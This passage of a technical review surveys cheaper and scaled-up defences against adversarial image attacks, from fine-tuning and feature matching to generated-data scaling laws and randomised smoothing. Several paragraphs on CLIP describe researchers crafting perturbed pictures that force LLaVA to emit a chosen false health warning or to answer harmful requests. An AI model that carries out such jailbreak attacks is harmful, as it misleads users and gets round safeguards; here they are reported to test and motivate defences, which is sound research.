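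The fine-tuning times exclude the ordinary training that came first, which took about 750 minutes on CIFAR-100. A developer without a trained model would therefore cut training time on that dataset by a factor of four rather than ten. The CIFAR-10 ratio is also unreliable, because the figures for the full run come from earlier work by Shafahi and colleagues, who used a different network and probably different hardware.

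The gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to overfitting in the full run. The early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues, which had a similar design, reached 57.7% robust accuracy under another 20-step attack. Ten epochs of fine-tuning therefore seems to produce a network several points less robust than a good full run does. Jeddi and colleagues didn't test their networks with AutoAttack, so the true gap is uncertain.

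Fine-tuning is most useful when someone else has already trained a good starting network. Jeddi and colleagues took a public ResNet-50 trained with about a billion extra images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet alone. In the same 32 hours, it reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% robust accuracy, 5 and 7.5 points higher than the standard ResNet-50. Running PGD on all the extra images would have taken far too much compute.

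### Copying the features of a robust network

Fine-tuning doesn't help a developer who wants to change the network's design, because a new design needs new weights. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, use an existing robust network, the teacher, to train a new one, the student. The student sees only ordinary pictures. Its training loss is:

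```
λ · L(S(x), y)  +  distance( g_S(x), g_T(x) )
```

Here S(x) is the student's answer, and g_S(x) and g_T(x) are the student's and teacher's features, the lists of numbers their second-to-last layers produce. The first term trains the student to predict the correct labels, and the second trains it to produce features like the teacher's, which adversarial training has made hard to disturb. The first term's weight, λ, is small (0.005 in the main CIFAR-10 test), but it can't be zero, because only that term trains the student's last layer, which scores the classes. If the two lists differ in length, an extra layer makes them match.

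Each update needs only one forward pass through the teacher beyond what ordinary training needs. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255 with 50 steps of AutoPGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The speed-ups in the table are those of Wong and colleagues.

| Training | Minutes | Minutes with teacher | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
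| PGD-7 | 1,808 | – | 85.50% | 48.38% |
| PGD-7 with speed-ups | 193 | – | 83.73% | 50.47% |
| Free, m = 8, with speed-ups | 58 | – | 77.74% | 45.20% |
| Matching, VGG11 teacher | 30 | 58 | 76.17% | 49.30% |
| Matching, ResNet-18 teacher | 32 | 92 | 80.32% | 48.67% |

Matching is about six times faster than PGD-7 with the same speed-ups if a teacher already exists, and two to three times faster if the developer has to train one. The advantage grows with each additional student. Five networks taught by the ResNet-18 would take about 3.7 hours in total, including training the teacher, against 16 hours for five PGD runs.

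However, the student is often no better than its teacher. The ResNet-18 teacher had 82.60% clean accuracy and 51.30% robust accuracy under a slightly weaker attack, so the larger student was probably worse on both measures. On Restricted ImageNet, the teacher was AlexNet, an old and simple network, with 87.67% clean and 75.24% robust accuracy. Its ResNet-50 student had 88.19% and 67.90%. A full PGD run on the ResNet-50 reached 95.47% and 84.36%, but took 254 hours, compared with 47 for teacher and student together. In both cases a developer could have just used the teacher. Matching clearly raised robustness with the VGG11 teacher, which had only 44.11% robust accuracy itself.

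Simple students copy complex teachers poorly, so a stronger teacher isn't enough to make them robust. Vaishnavi and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 to teach several networks on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 1. A ResNet-50 student reached 47.54% robust accuracy and a ResNet-18 reached 40.56%. A VGG11 reached only 23.74%, compared with 46.08% when it was adversarially trained itself. The researchers suspect that small networks cannot represent the features that larger ones use.

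Copying the teacher's final answers instead of its features, the usual form of knowledge distillation, worked much worse. Goldblum and colleagues had earlier reported that it gave some robustness without attacking the student during training. Vaishnavi and colleagues reproduced this effect but found that it came from gradient masking. The method divides the output scores by 30 during training, and the student learns to produce very large scores to compensate. Without that division at test time, the gradients vanish and attacks fail. When Vaishnavi and colleagues restored the division, robust accuracy fell to 2.83% with a ResNet-18 teacher and 20.89% with a VGG11. Feature matching kept 46% to 47% in the same test. Vaishnavi and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack on feature matching, and Square Attack would be a useful further check.

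Copying a trained model's answers can work for a defence called randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. This defence can guarantee that no change to the picture below a certain size alters the vote. IBM Research's *Improving the efficiency of adversarial robustness defenses* reports that adding adversarial training to randomised smoothing made training take at least five times as much computation as using random noise alone. The researchers trained one teacher model this way, then trained students to match its answers on noisy pictures. The students kept the teacher's guaranteed robustness over several generations, and training them took about as much computation as training with noise alone.

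### Fine-tuning vision-language encoders

Fine-tuning matters most for models whose original training few developers could repeat. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, a program compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the classes. Without a defence, CLIP's accuracy is practically zero even against attacks of size 2/255.

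TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on labelled pictures perturbed with PGD. It uses the usual classifier loss, scoring each class by the similarity between the picture and that class's sentence. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues point out that this trains the encoder only against the sentences for ImageNet's thousand classes, so it can distort how pictures relate to other text. The similarity also ignores an embedding's length, which other programs built on CLIP may rely on.

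Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for a picture x is:

```
max over z within ε of x of  ‖ φ(z) − φ₀(x) ‖²
```

Here φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original. PGD searches for the altered picture z whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of x, and the training update then moves z's embedding back towards that original. Like representation matching, FARE copies a teacher's features, but its teacher is the undefended CLIP, so the robustness has to come from training on the attacked pictures.

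Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps, and estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The original training processed 12.8 billion pictures and the fine-tuning processed 2.6 million, or 0.02% as many. The attack multiplies the work per picture by about ten, so a rough count also gives 0.2%.

They tested a large version of CLIP on 13 datasets outside ImageNet, using two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with 100 steps each. The averages were:

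| Encoder and training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at the same training budget. Its half-point lead in robustness at 4/255 means little because it comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which even the original CLIP does barely better than guessing. On ImageNet, TeCoA is clearly more robust because it was trained on the dataset's labels.

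On pictures unlike those in ImageNet, accuracy can fall much more than the averages suggest. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with the milder FARE encoder and to 18.3% with the stronger one. TeCoA at 4/255 cut accuracy on flower species from 79.2% to 38.4%. A developer who checks only ImageNet would miss these drops. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tries to limit them by adding two terms that use the original CLIP to TeCoA's loss function.

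Low-rank adapters reduce memory use during adversarial fine-tuning, but they hardly reduce the computation. An adapter freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,384 trainable weights instead of about a million. But every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole frozen network. An update with ten attack steps takes 23 units of computation by the count used earlier, and an adapter saves at most one of them by not computing gradients for the frozen weights.

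Many chatbots that accept pictures use CLIP, and a FARE encoder can replace the original without further training. Schlarmann and colleagues tried this with LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. They altered pictures to make LLaVA output an exact target sentence, such as a false health warning, and tested six such sentences on 25 pictures each. With a budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP and never with the encoders trained at that budget. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps because a 500-step attack succeeded much less often and would have made weak defences look good.

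Making the model give any wrong answer is easier than making it give a specific one. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA scored 68.3% on unaltered pictures with the stronger FARE encoder and 74.5% with the original. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 30.5% with the FARE encoder and zero with the original. It also described objects that weren't in the picture more often with the FARE encoder than with the original.

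These budgets are small, and later work often uses smaller ones. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains at 1/255 with two attack steps and at 2/255 with ten, though it tests with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can use a much larger budget. Schlarmann and colleagues used altered pictures to try to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. At 16/255, the attack raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 24 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. At 64/255, there were 36 harmful answers with the original encoder and 23 with FARE. They call this test preliminary because a better attack might produce more harmful answers.

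A robust image encoder also does not protect against altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs its own adversarial fine-tuning, and adapts the same kind of loss to changes in wording.

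## Buying robustness with more data and computation, 2018 to 2026

Researchers have built the most robust image classifiers by training larger networks for longer on far more images, rather than by trying to save computation. On CIFAR-10, this has raised robust accuracy from 44% to almost 74%, but each further percentage point needs a much larger increase in computation than the last.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

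Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do far better on attacked training pictures than on attacked new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested that the dataset's 50,000 training pictures may be too few. They proved that in one artificial task, robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning.

The task has two classes. Each class has an average input, a list of d numbers, and one average is the negative of the other. Each example is its class's average plus random noise. A simple learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

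Suppose d is 10,000, every number in the class averages is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. After one training example, each weight is mostly noise, and about 4,200 of them have the wrong sign. The classifier is still right more than 99.9% of the time on ordinary inputs, because the errors cancel out over so many numbers. But if an attacker can change each number by 0.5, they can shift it against the sign of its weight, so that every weight, however noisy, contributes to lowering the score. Accuracy then falls almost to zero. More examples average out the noise in the weights, raising robust accuracy to about 29% with four examples and over 99% with ten.

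If the inputs get longer and noisier together, so that one example is still just enough for high clean accuracy, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples d, the number of values in it, so a robust learner would need twice as many examples for the same ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better.

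The extra examples aren't necessary in every task. In a second artificial task, every number in an input is exactly +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel. A classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which probably helps explain why robustness was so much easier to achieve on MNIST. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into an MNIST network, the network needed fewer examples to become robust. The same step made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

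Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in some simple tasks, extra training examples at first widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers.

### Unlabelled pictures

Labelling pictures takes people's time, but the second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels because it measures how much an attack changes the network's output. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack in a similar way and used unlabelled pictures to reduce the part that doesn't depend on labels.

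Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, applied this idea to CIFAR-10, whose pictures come from a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Most of that collection shows things outside the ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh answer for "none of these". They used it to pick the 50,000 new pictures most likely to belong to each class, excluding any that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test picture. An ordinary network then labelled these 500,000 pictures, and they used TRADES to train a second network on these and the original CIFAR-10 training pictures.

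The result was 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Attacking the pictures during training was still essential, because a network trained on the same 550,000 pictures without attacks reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

Labelling the extra pictures added very little robustness. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled pictures, so Carmon and colleagues could train with and without those labels. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra pictures, 86.0% with the pictures but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled pictures gave higher robust accuracy than 50,000 labels alone. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled pictures gave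 over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones did.

The gains shrink as the number of pictures grows. The first 100,000 extra pictures gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that they had trouble finding comparable settings for different amounts of data. A developer also needs a source of suitable pictures, which exists for CIFAR-10 but not for many other datasets.

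### Pictures from diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that makes new pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generators, including diffusion models, only on CIFAR-10's own training pictures, then used the generated pictures as extra training data. They reached 66.10% robust accuracy, nine points above the previous best result without outside pictures.

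This is surprising, because the generator was trained on the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier, so it can't supply new facts about cats or ships. It probably helps by filling in the space between the original pictures, so that the classifier can't memorise them. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic pictures drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution improved robustness somewhat, which fits this explanation. Realism still matters, though. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three kinds of generator, and only the pictures from a diffusion model prevented robust overfitting.

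*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* describes what happened when researchers switched to a newer diffusion model. To get their first million pictures, they generated five million and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest. An epoch still contained 50,000 pictures, of which 70% or 80% were generated, so training on the new pictures took no extra computation per epoch. These are the results for a Wide ResNet trained for 400 epochs, under AutoAttack:

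| Generated pictures | Best version during training | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

After the first million, more generated pictures hardly helped a network of this size trained for this long, but they made longer training worthwhile. With 20 million generated pictures, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated pictures, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%. So more computation is of little use to a developer who has only the original pictures.

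The quality of the generated images also affects robustness. FID measures this quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. Training on a million images generated in five steps, with an FID of 35.5, gave 57.8% robust accuracy, while a million generated in twenty steps, with an FID of 1.8, gave 63.4%.

The largest run trained a network with 267 million weights on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, using eight A100 GPUs. It reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same recipe reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy, where the previous best robust accuracy without outside images was 34.64%.

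### How slowly accuracy grows with computation

Debenedetti and colleagues set out to measure how much longer developers could improve robustness by adding computation. Their 320 CIFAR-10 models differed in network size, number of attack steps, training loss, length of training, and whether the data included one million generated pictures. The researchers divided the range of training computation into 19 bins, took the most robust model in each, and fitted a power law:

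```
robust accuracy  =  C × (FLOPs)^0.01
```

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.02, so a network at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Carbon dioxide emissions grow with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase multiplies them and the electricity bill by 10^0.95, or about 9.

To estimate electricity use, Debenedetti and colleagues repeatedly measured the power drawn by the GPUs and multiplied the average by the training time, then by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads. They assumed that each kilowatt-hour cost $0.12 and produced 566 grams of carbon dioxide.

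One of their longest runs, 400 epochs of a large Wide ResNet with ten attack steps, takes more than 16 days on four V100s, or about 1,540 GPU-hours. If each GPU draws 300 watts, the run uses roughly 730 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $87 and emits about 410 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Renting the GPUs at the Google Cloud price quoted earlier would cost about $3,800, so electricity is a small part of the bill. A run with ten times the computation would emit about 3.7 tonnes and gain one or two points of robust accuracy.

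The power law describes these 320 models better than it predicts future progress. It implies that raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would take five million times the computation, but several teams had already passed 70% with far less. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves noted that accuracy grew much faster with computation when they trained on generated pictures.

### A scaling formula with a ceiling

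Bartoldson and colleagues made the pictures themselves part of the formula. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from three generators, and they also ran one of these with fewer steps to get worse pictures on purpose. They tried three ways of fitting the results, which led to similar conclusions. The main one is:

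```
L   =  6.69 / N^0.24  +  B′ / D^0.23  +  E′

B′  =  9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28
E′  =  0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16
```

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test pictures, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and doubling the network removes about 15% of it. The second term is the loss from having too few pictures, and doubling the pictures also removes about 15% of it. The third term, E′, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited pictures. Poor pictures raise E′. They also lower B′, so adding more of them removes less loss.

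A second fitted line turns the loss into robust accuracy:

```
robust accuracy  =  1.2575  −  0.7496 × L
```

The best network Bartoldson and colleagues trained had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million pictures. With an FID of 1.65, the score of their best generator, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which corresponds to a predicted robust accuracy of 73.6%. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The match is slightly less close than it looks, because they fitted the formula to a 40-step PGD test, which usually gives an accuracy about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

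About four-fifths of the remaining loss is a floor that more computation can't reduce. With pictures of this quality, the formula gives a ceiling of about 84%, however large the network and the dataset. Perfect pictures, with an FID of zero, would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the ceiling to about 90%.

Training computation, in FLOPs, is roughly 7,822 × N × D. The constant is so large partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the picture, and partly because the attack makes each update take 9 times as much computation. The best network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If a developer used ten times as much computation and divided it well between a larger network and more pictures, the formula gives about 76%. Matching people, whom Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect pictures, or about 3,000 years of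 work for 25,000 high-end GPUs. This estimate extrapolates almost a billion times beyond any run they made, so its exact size means little, but it would have to be too high by a huge factor for this approach to be practical.

The formula is more useful for deciding how to use a realistic amount of training computation. According to it, the 70.69% network described above was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more pictures, and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify a picture. To reduce that further, a developer can use a network half the best size and make up the lost robustness with about 10% more training computation.

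Neither team counted the computation used to generate the images. Debenedetti and colleagues considered it negligible because many training runs can share the same million images. This computation is harder to dismiss for the 73.71% network, which used 300 million different images.

### Why the two studies differ

One team stalled near 60% while the other approached 74%, and the amount of data explains much of the difference. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated pictures, and they trained many of their models without any. In much of their study, they used added computation for a larger network, more attack steps or more passes over the same pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the number of pictures and the size of the network together.

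In *Better Diffusion Models*, the run with 20 million images gained 3.6 points from six times the computation. That works out to an exponent of about 0.03, three times the one Debenedetti and colleagues found.

They also had trouble reproducing earlier results. One of their models followed the published recipe of Gowal and colleagues for a network with 63.58% robust accuracy but reached only 59.92%. They checked their code and settings without finding the cause. Their best model reached 60.14%. They suspect that the published methods depend on small details, but a hidden flaw in their training program could have lowered the accuracy of the strongest settings and made the curve look flatter.

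Debenedetti and colleagues fitted a power law with no ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a loss with a floor, but the two curves give similar estimates of the computation needed to reach 90% robust accuracy. Starting from the 73.71% network, the power law's exponent of 0.01 implies about 500 million times more computation, and Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 10³⁰ FLOPs implies about 700 million times more. The close agreement is partly luck, because 0.01 is rounded and a small change in it would change the first estimate enormously. Still, both studies support the view that computation alone will not bring robust accuracy near 90%. They disagree mainly about how much robustness a developer can get with today's methods before the curve flattens, and the higher figure is more convincing because it comes from a network that someone actually trained.

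### Attacked pictures that people misread

To investigate the 90% ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people classified each attacked picture and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the original versions. The language model GPT-4 also classified the attacked pictures.

The people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly classify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the formula.

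A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, meaning that the attack seemed to have destroyed the evidence for the original label. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog. In the rest, no class was clear. Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

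This is a reasonable explanation for part of the ceiling. An attacker who wants to fool a robust network has to change the features that people also use, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a budget of 8/255 can sometimes redraw a dog's muzzle over a horse's. But the study is too small to establish that the true limit is 90%:

- All three people belonged to the research team. They knew the dataset and presumably what the study was about.
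- Nobody showed them the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, so 90.46% is an upper estimate.
- They also misread more than one in ten of the original pictures. Some of the "invalid" pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack.
- The attack targeted the network. An attack designed to confuse people might lower their score much further.

The corrected score of 79.49% should be treated with caution because the researchers removed only pictures the network had got wrong, which could only raise its score. A fair revision of the benchmark would have to choose which pictures to remove without using any particular network's errors.

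Invalid pictures may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the ordinary ten-step training attack had turned one picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The network would still be trained to label it "horse". Filtering out such pictures might improve robustness, but the researchers left this for later work.

### Results in 2026 and on ImageNet

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's features as well as its pictures. These features are the numbers the model computes internally while removing noise. They add a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier for producing similar features on attacked pictures. The diffusion model stays fixed, and the finished classifier runs without it.

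The new term can replace some of the training. With a million generated pictures, a Wide ResNet trained with the term for 400 epochs reached 64.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same network without it needed 800 epochs to reach 63.96%. The benefit shrinks in larger runs. With 50 million pictures and a vision transformer, a design that divides the picture into small patches, the term raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. That clean accuracy nearly equals the 95.2% of the ordinary network in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 comparison, though the best ordinary classifiers now make almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10.

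Huang and colleagues tested whether any network trained on noisy pictures would work as well as the diffusion model. They replaced the diffusion model with a similar network that had learned to classify noisy pictures instead of cleaning them. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% of a run without the new term, so learning to generate pictures seems to produce more useful features than learning to classify them.

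On ImageNet, they adversarially trained DINOv3 networks, which had already learned general features from unlabelled pictures, at a budget of 4/255. They also generated four million full-size pictures. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training on ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 71.91%, 49.40% | 73.75%, 51.62% |
| With generated pictures | 74.40%, 54.34% | 74.67%, 54.88% |
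| With generated pictures and diffusion features | 76.30%, 56.42% | 76.86%, 55.53% |

Generated images therefore help on full-size photographs too, even though ImageNet already contains 1.28 million photographs. Part of the networks' accuracy also comes from the enormous amount of computation used to train DINOv3, which developers can download without repeating that computation.

Across these studies, the highest robust accuracies under AutoAttack are:

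| Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.67% | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 95.56% | 64.01% | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8/255 | 65.19% | 31.30% | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* |
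| ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.30% | 56.42% | Huang and colleagues |

The ImageNet figure isn't directly comparable with the others because its budget is half as large. The Tiny-ImageNet result relied on a generator trained on all of ImageNet. With a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy was 23.40%.

Both scaling studies used only CIFAR-10, so nobody yet knows whether ImageNet has a similar ceiling. Debenedetti and colleagues judged that repeating their study on ImageNet would take an impractical amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues expect attacks to also produce some invalid pictures at higher resolutions, but the number is unknown.

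## Cleaning or randomising the input instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and alter the picture before classifying it. One way is to add random noise to many copies of the picture and use the classifier's most common answer. Another is to have a second network clean the picture first. Neither method requires attacks during training, but both add computation each time a picture is classified.

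### Randomised smoothing

An adversarial change works by moving thousands of pixel values in carefully chosen directions, and much larger random noise can drown it out. Randomised smoothing, the noisy vote mentioned earlier, relies on this and adds fresh bell-shaped noise to every copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this vote guarantees:

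```
R  =  (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A)  −  Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

R is the certified radius, meaning that no change to the picture with an L2 norm below R can alter the result of the vote. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies assigned to the winning class and the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28.

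Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog" and the other 10% "cat". Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the noisy copies around it. In the worst case, the boundary between dogs and cats is flat and 0.64 away from the picture, so moving the picture 0.64 straight towards it puts half the copies on each side and ties the vote. With any other boundary that gives the same 90%, the attacker needs at least as large a change.

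The formula assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, nobody can compute the true shares for a neural network, so the program estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for its share. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph.

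Answering without a certificate is much faster. A vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and gave 65% clean accuracy. The program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to force abstentions by making the vote close.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the program classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12%, with 44% clean accuracy. Larger radii need more noise, because the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies agree. More noise also hides more of the picture, which lowers clean accuracy.

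A better attack can't lower a certified accuracy, but the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the usual per-pixel tests allow. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a third of a brightness level, while RobustBench's ImageNet budget allows four levels. Changing every value by four levels makes an L2 change of about 6, so the two kinds of accuracy are not comparable.

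### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

Smoothing works badly with an ordinary classifier, which wasn't trained on very noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy pictures. This doesn't require generating attacks, so each update takes about as much computation as in ordinary training, but the developer still has to train a new network.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining the classifier by placing a denoiser, a network that removes random noise, in front of it. The program adds noise to each copy of the input, denoises it and then classifies it. The formula treats the denoiser and classifier as a single classifier, so the certificate remains valid. The denoiser only has to remove the noise that the program added, which is much easier than recognising or undoing an attack.

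They first trained the denoiser to reproduce the original picture, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier would give the same answer for the denoised picture as for the original. Fine-tuning requires the classifier's gradients, so when they had no access to its weights, they used other classifiers as substitutes. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4% without a denoiser to 33% with access to the weights and 31% with substitutes. They also protected commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, which customers can query but not retrain.

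The denoiser still needed training, with a separate one for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a public diffusion model, which has already learned to remove noise of many strengths, so they did no training for their main results. Their program finds the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ and runs the model once from there.

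These are the ImageNet results. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noisy pictures | 67%, 49% | 57%, 37% | 44%, 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 60%, 33% | 38%, 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 82.8%, 71.1% | 77.1%, 54.3% | 60.0%, 13.1% |

Some of the improvement in the last row comes from a better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used one with 305 million weights and 88.6% accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas the other two rows use a ResNet-50. The advantage also disappears at large radii, such as 3, where the best specially trained network in their comparison had 23.4% certified accuracy. They suggest this happens because the diffusion model generates details that belong to another class when a picture is very noisy.

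Invented details also explain why one denoising pass worked better than the full diffusion process. The full process adds a little fresh noise at every step, which destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with plausible guesses. A single pass gives a blurrier picture that is more faithful to the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* describes a related problem, in which errors build up over several denoising steps until the result differs substantially from the clean picture. But Carlini and colleagues found that several steps can help if they add no fresh noise. A newer method of this kind, which runs the diffusion model 35 times, raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on very noisy CIFAR-10 pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%.

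A little fine-tuning can make up for a weaker classifier. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained only on that dataset reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while a vision transformer trained on far more images reached 63.0%. After Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the Wide ResNet on denoised images, its certified accuracy rose to 63.8%.

The CIFAR-10 system, which uses the vision transformer, processes 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 GPU, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. Developers can use the approach even without training data. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applies it to CLIP and adapts the denoiser to each task using a few images that the diffusion model generates.

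### Diffusion purification

Purification uses a generative model to clean the picture and then classifies the result, usually without a vote or a guarantee. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from public diffusion models and ordinary classifiers. It first mixes the picture x with random noise:

```
noisy picture  =  √α · x  +  √(1 − α) · noise
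```

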